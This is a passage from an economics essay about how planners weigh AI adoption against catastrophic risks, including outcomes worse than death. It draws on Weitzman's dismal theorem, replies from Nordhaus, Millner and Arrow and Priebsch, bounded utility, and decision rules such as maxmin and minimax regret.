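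Rejecting AI doesn't solve the planner's problem if a permanent tyranny could also arise without it. Suppose H is a billion times V1. The decision can then depend on a change in the chance of permanent misery that is too small for anyone to detect. The planner should adopt an AI that lowers that chance by one in a billion even if it will almost certainly kill everyone, and refuse one that raises it by one in a billion even if it would otherwise be perfect.

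The average of H can be infinite even if every possible outcome is only finitely bad. Suppose H is 2V1 in half of all worse-than-death outcomes, 4V1 in a quarter, 8V1 in an eighth, and so on. Each possibility adds V1 to the average, and there are infinitely many of them, so the average is infinite. This is the St. Petersburg paradox with losses instead of winnings. In the original, a coin-tossing game pays 1, 2, 4, 8 or more ducats, depending on how many tosses it takes to get heads, and its expected winnings are infinite. Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, quote Cramer's remark from 1728 that no reasonable man would pay 20 ducats to play.

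### The dismal theorem

Climate economists met the same problem some years before economists modeling AI risk did. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) compares the present with a future about two centuries away. Present consumption is set to 1, and future consumption, C, is uncertain because nobody knows how much damage warming will do. Weitzman calculates how much present consumption people should give up to have one more unit for certain in the future.

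With CRRA utility, an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−γ), where C is consumption relative to today's level. If γ is 2, an extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much to someone with a hundredth of present consumption, and utility falls without limit as C approaches zero. The amount people should give up today for one more unit in the future is the discounted average of C^(−γ) over all possible futures, so it depends on how quickly disasters become less likely as they get worse.

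If the logarithm of C follows a bell curve and people know how wide the curve is, the probability of a disaster shrinks faster than C^(−γ) grows, so the average of C^(−γ) is finite. But people have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the widths that could fit the data gives a curve with fat tails, where the probability of extreme outcomes falls much more slowly. On one such curve, a log C of −20 is about 1,000 times less likely than a log C of −10, but with γ = 2 it makes an extra unit of consumption almost 500 million times more valuable. The average is therefore infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it thin enough for the average to be finite. Weitzman calls this result the dismal theorem.

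To get a finite answer, Weitzman adds a minimum level of consumption, D, below which people die, and gives death a utility of zero. If γ is 2,

D = 1 / (1 + λ)

where λ (lambda) is the value of a life as a multiple of present consumption. This is the same curve that Jones uses. Setting λ to Jones's 6 gives a D of one-seventh, the level at which his flow utility reaches zero. Weitzman starts from about 100, largely because he compares a whole life with a single year's consumption. He thinks the right figure for the survival of civilization, or of life on Earth, is presumably much higher.

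| λ | Minimum consumption, as a share of today's | Consumption worth giving up to avoid a 0.5% chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14% | 3% |
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |

Weitzman gives the 83% figure, and the other two percentages follow from the same formula. The bound makes the answer finite, but the answer now depends on a number nobody knows well. As λ grows without limit, so does the amount of present consumption a person would give up for one guaranteed unit of future consumption.

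Nothing in this repaired model is worse than death. The losses become enormous because life is worth so much more than death, so a floor at death limits them only if the value of being alive also has a limit. Adding outcomes worse than death requires estimating how far below death they are, H, which the wage and safety data behind Weitzman's figure of 100 don't cover.

Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among the catastrophes that might compare with climate change. He worries less about asteroids, because astronomers know a good deal about their orbits and past collisions. By that standard, AI risk is at least as hard to assess as climate change, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to base estimates on.

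### How other economists responded

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects to utility functions that treat zero consumption as infinitely bad. Such a function would imply that people should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if its chance of hitting Earth is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thinks it makes more sense to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

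He also doubts that the tails are fat enough. Using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he looks at how often output collapsed over a decade and how quickly the frequency falls as collapses get larger. With the tail he finds, the theorem holds only if γ is about 4 or more, which is higher than economists usually estimate. This is a good answer for wars and depressions, but the data can't include a permanent worldwide regime, because there has never been one. Nordhaus himself names "robotic enslavement" as one of the exotic events that call for careful attention to tails.

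He also points out that the dismal theorem contains no policies, and that an outcome no policy can prevent shouldn't affect the choice between policies. The same reasoning applies to AI, since H drops out of the adoption rule if the worse-than-death outcome is equally likely with and without AI.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, finds that arguments about the shape of the tail don't solve the problem. Physical limits may prevent extreme warming by any given date, but the usual damage formulas leave people with some consumption even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. When γ is 1 or more, any nonzero probability of zero consumption makes expected welfare infinitely bad, even without fat tails.

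Millner therefore blames the utility function and suggests one that stays finite at zero consumption. He cites a theorem by Chichilnisky, which implies that with bounded utility, events below some small probability can't change which of two policies is better. But that threshold depends on the bound, so small probabilities can still change the decision. With H at 100V1, a 0.05% chance of misery is enough to make Jones's planner reject AI.

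Social welfare may have no lower bound even if each person's utility does. Suppose, using numbers that fit Millner's formula, that people differ in a trait φ (phi) and that a person with no consumption has a utility of −2^φ. This is finite for everyone, but if the share of people with each value of φ falls by only 39% for each extra unit, the disutility grows faster than the number of people shrinks, and average utility is negative infinity. In a real population the average would be finite, but a few extremely cautious people could determine it, much as one answer of −39 can dominate the average in a health survey.

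Millner also considers population. If total welfare counts only living people, starvation partly limits the loss of welfare, because fewer people are left to suffer as consumption approaches zero. A regime that keeps its captives alive removes that limit, so the argument for climate catastrophes doesn't apply to the worst AI outcomes.

Arrow and Priebsch go back to the axioms behind expected utility. Suppose a planner prefers policy A to policy B, and some gamble X has an expected utility of minus infinity. Adding any chance of X to policy A then makes it worse than B, which violates an axiom that A must still be preferred to B if the chance of X is small enough. Economists can either exclude gambles like X or bound the utility function, and Arrow and Priebsch explore functions bounded both above and below. They note that the postulates of Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory,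 imply bounded utility, although Savage seems not to have realized this when he first published them.

Someone who accepts Savage's postulates therefore has a reason to put a floor under welfare. The postulates don't say where it should be.

### At death, below death, or nowhere

In Jones's single gamble with γ = 2, 10% growth and no risk of extinction, the highest acceptable h is 4.9% if welfare cannot fall below the level of death. If AI could leave everyone permanently at a flow utility of −70, the limit would be 0.43%, and with no floor it would be zero.

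Jones's calibration determines only how high welfare can go. With γ = 2, flow utility can rise only from today's 6 to the ceiling of 7. The modeller must choose separately how far it can fall below zero, because that can't be inferred from what Americans pay for safer cars.

In a simpler gamble, everyone stays at a welfare level of 6 without AI, while AI brings either 7 forever or a permanent state that is d below death, with death set at 0. The planner should accept a probability of failure of up to 1/(7 + d). The calibration provides the 7 but not d, which needs another source.

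The ceiling on welfare keeps unlimited gains from dominating the decision, and a floor would do the same for unlimited losses. This argument supports having a floor somewhere, but not specifically at death.

The best argument for a floor at death is that people who would rather be dead can usually die, so a life can't stay far below zero for long. That may be reasonable for poverty or illness, but it fails in the case that matters here, where an AI or a regime prevents people from dying. A floor at death also conflicts with the health interviews.

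Setting no lower bound on welfare avoids claiming to know how bad outcomes can get. But I would not want anyone to set AI policy that way, because it leaves the planner comparing one-in-a-billion differences in probability that nobody can measure.

A finite floor below death has fewer problems, though any particular number is hard to defend. A floor of −7 would be as far below death as the ceiling is above it, but there's no evidence that the worst life is only as bad as the best one is good. The lower limit of −1 from health economics comes from the researchers' rescaling. A floor on flow utility also isn't enough by itself to limit H, which depends on how many beings suffer and for how long. If the bad future contained 1,000 times as many minds as the good one, and all of them counted equally, H would be 1,000 times as large with the same floor.

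### Is it reasonable to leave these outcomes out?

Modellers have a fair case for ignoring outcomes worse than death. A simple model is easier to understand, there are no data on H, and the outcomes are speculative. Jones says the aim is to clarify the economic forces involved, not to give an exact answer. The convention is also used outside AI. *When opposites attract* evaluates 250 climate policies under which welfare could drop to zero, and treats zero as human extinction.

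Simplicity is the weakest of these reasons, since including the outcome adds only one term to the adoption rule. The lack of data is a real difficulty, but Jones included extinction anyway, using yearly risks he made up. A very unlikely outcome can also be worth planning for. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, points out that the UN's climate panel uses "extremely unlikely" for probabilities of up to 5%, a range that includes most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes.

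Leaving the outcome out is also an assumption, equivalent to setting h to zero. Merging it with extinction is equivalent to setting H to zero. Suppose the true risks are a 4% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of a worse-than-death outcome with H equal to 10V1. If the worse outcome is omitted, the risk is 4%, which is below the 4.9% cutoff, so the planner would accept AI. Merging it with extinction raises the risk to 4.1% and leads to the same decision. When H is included, the two risks are equivalent to a 5.1% chance of extinction, so the planner should reject AI. Weitzman similarly criticizes climate models that treat small, imprecise probabilities as if they were exactly zero.

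A better defence of leaving out outcomes worse than death is that if H can be anything, a modeller can choose it to get whatever answer they like. In this example, H = V1 favours AI and H = 10V1 doesn't. Leaving the outcome out at least avoids hiding the decision in a number that readers can't check, but so does showing the answer for many values of H.

### Deciding without knowing H or h

One option is to report how bad the outcome would have to be to change the decision. If AI carries a 2% risk of extinction and h is 0.1%, the planner should reject AI once H exceeds about 28 times V1. Readers can then argue about whether any plausible future is that bad, which is easier than agreeing on one value of H.

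Nordhaus suggests another test, using building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners might first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, then include rarer ones, down to 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the best distance from the fault stops changing, they can ignore even rarer earthquakes; otherwise, the policy depends on the tail of the distribution.

The same test works for H. Suppose an outcome with H = V1 has a 0.1% chance, and each tenfold increase in badness lowers the probability by some fixed factor. The table shows the combined weight of these outcomes in percentage points of extinction risk.

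| Worst H included | Each step 100 times rarer | Each step 10 times rarer | Each step 5 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10V1 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 100V1 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| 1,000V1 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 1.6 |
| 10,000V1 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 3.2 |
| 100,000V1 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 6.4 |

If each step is 100 times rarer, the planner can stop adding steps almost immediately and doesn't need to know where the floor is. If each step is only five times rarer, the total passes Jones's 4.9% cutoff between 10,000V1 and 100,000V1, so whether to adopt AI depends on where the floor is. With a floor at 1,000V1, the planner would reach the same decision in all three columns, provided there was no other risk. Nobody knows which column is closest to the truth, but that is a narrower question than how bad things can get.

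Planners can also use a rule that doesn't require a single probability. Millner mentions several such rules, and notes that some economists think expected utility suits only risks with known probabilities. Others hold that a rational person should always settle on a best estimate. Under maxmin expected utility, a planner considers a range of probabilities, evaluates each option at the one least favourable to it, and picks the option that does best. Under minimax regret, a planner picks the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from what would have been best in hindsight.

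Suppose the risk of extinction is 2%, H is 10V1, and h is known only to lie between 0 and 0.5%. At the midpoint of 0.25%, the total is equivalent to a 4.75% risk of extinction, just under the cutoff, so expected utility favours adopting AI. Maxmin uses 0.5%, which brings the total to 7.5% and rules out AI. Minimax regret narrowly favours adopting AI, because wrongly adopting it would lose at most 2.6% of V1, while wrongly rejecting it could lose 2.9%.

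These rules still need a finite H, because without a floor the worst case is infinitely bad. They also depend on which probabilities the planner treats as unknown. If the chance of a permanent tyranny without AI could also be as high as 0.5%, and the planner assumes the worst case for both options, maxmin switches to favouring AI.
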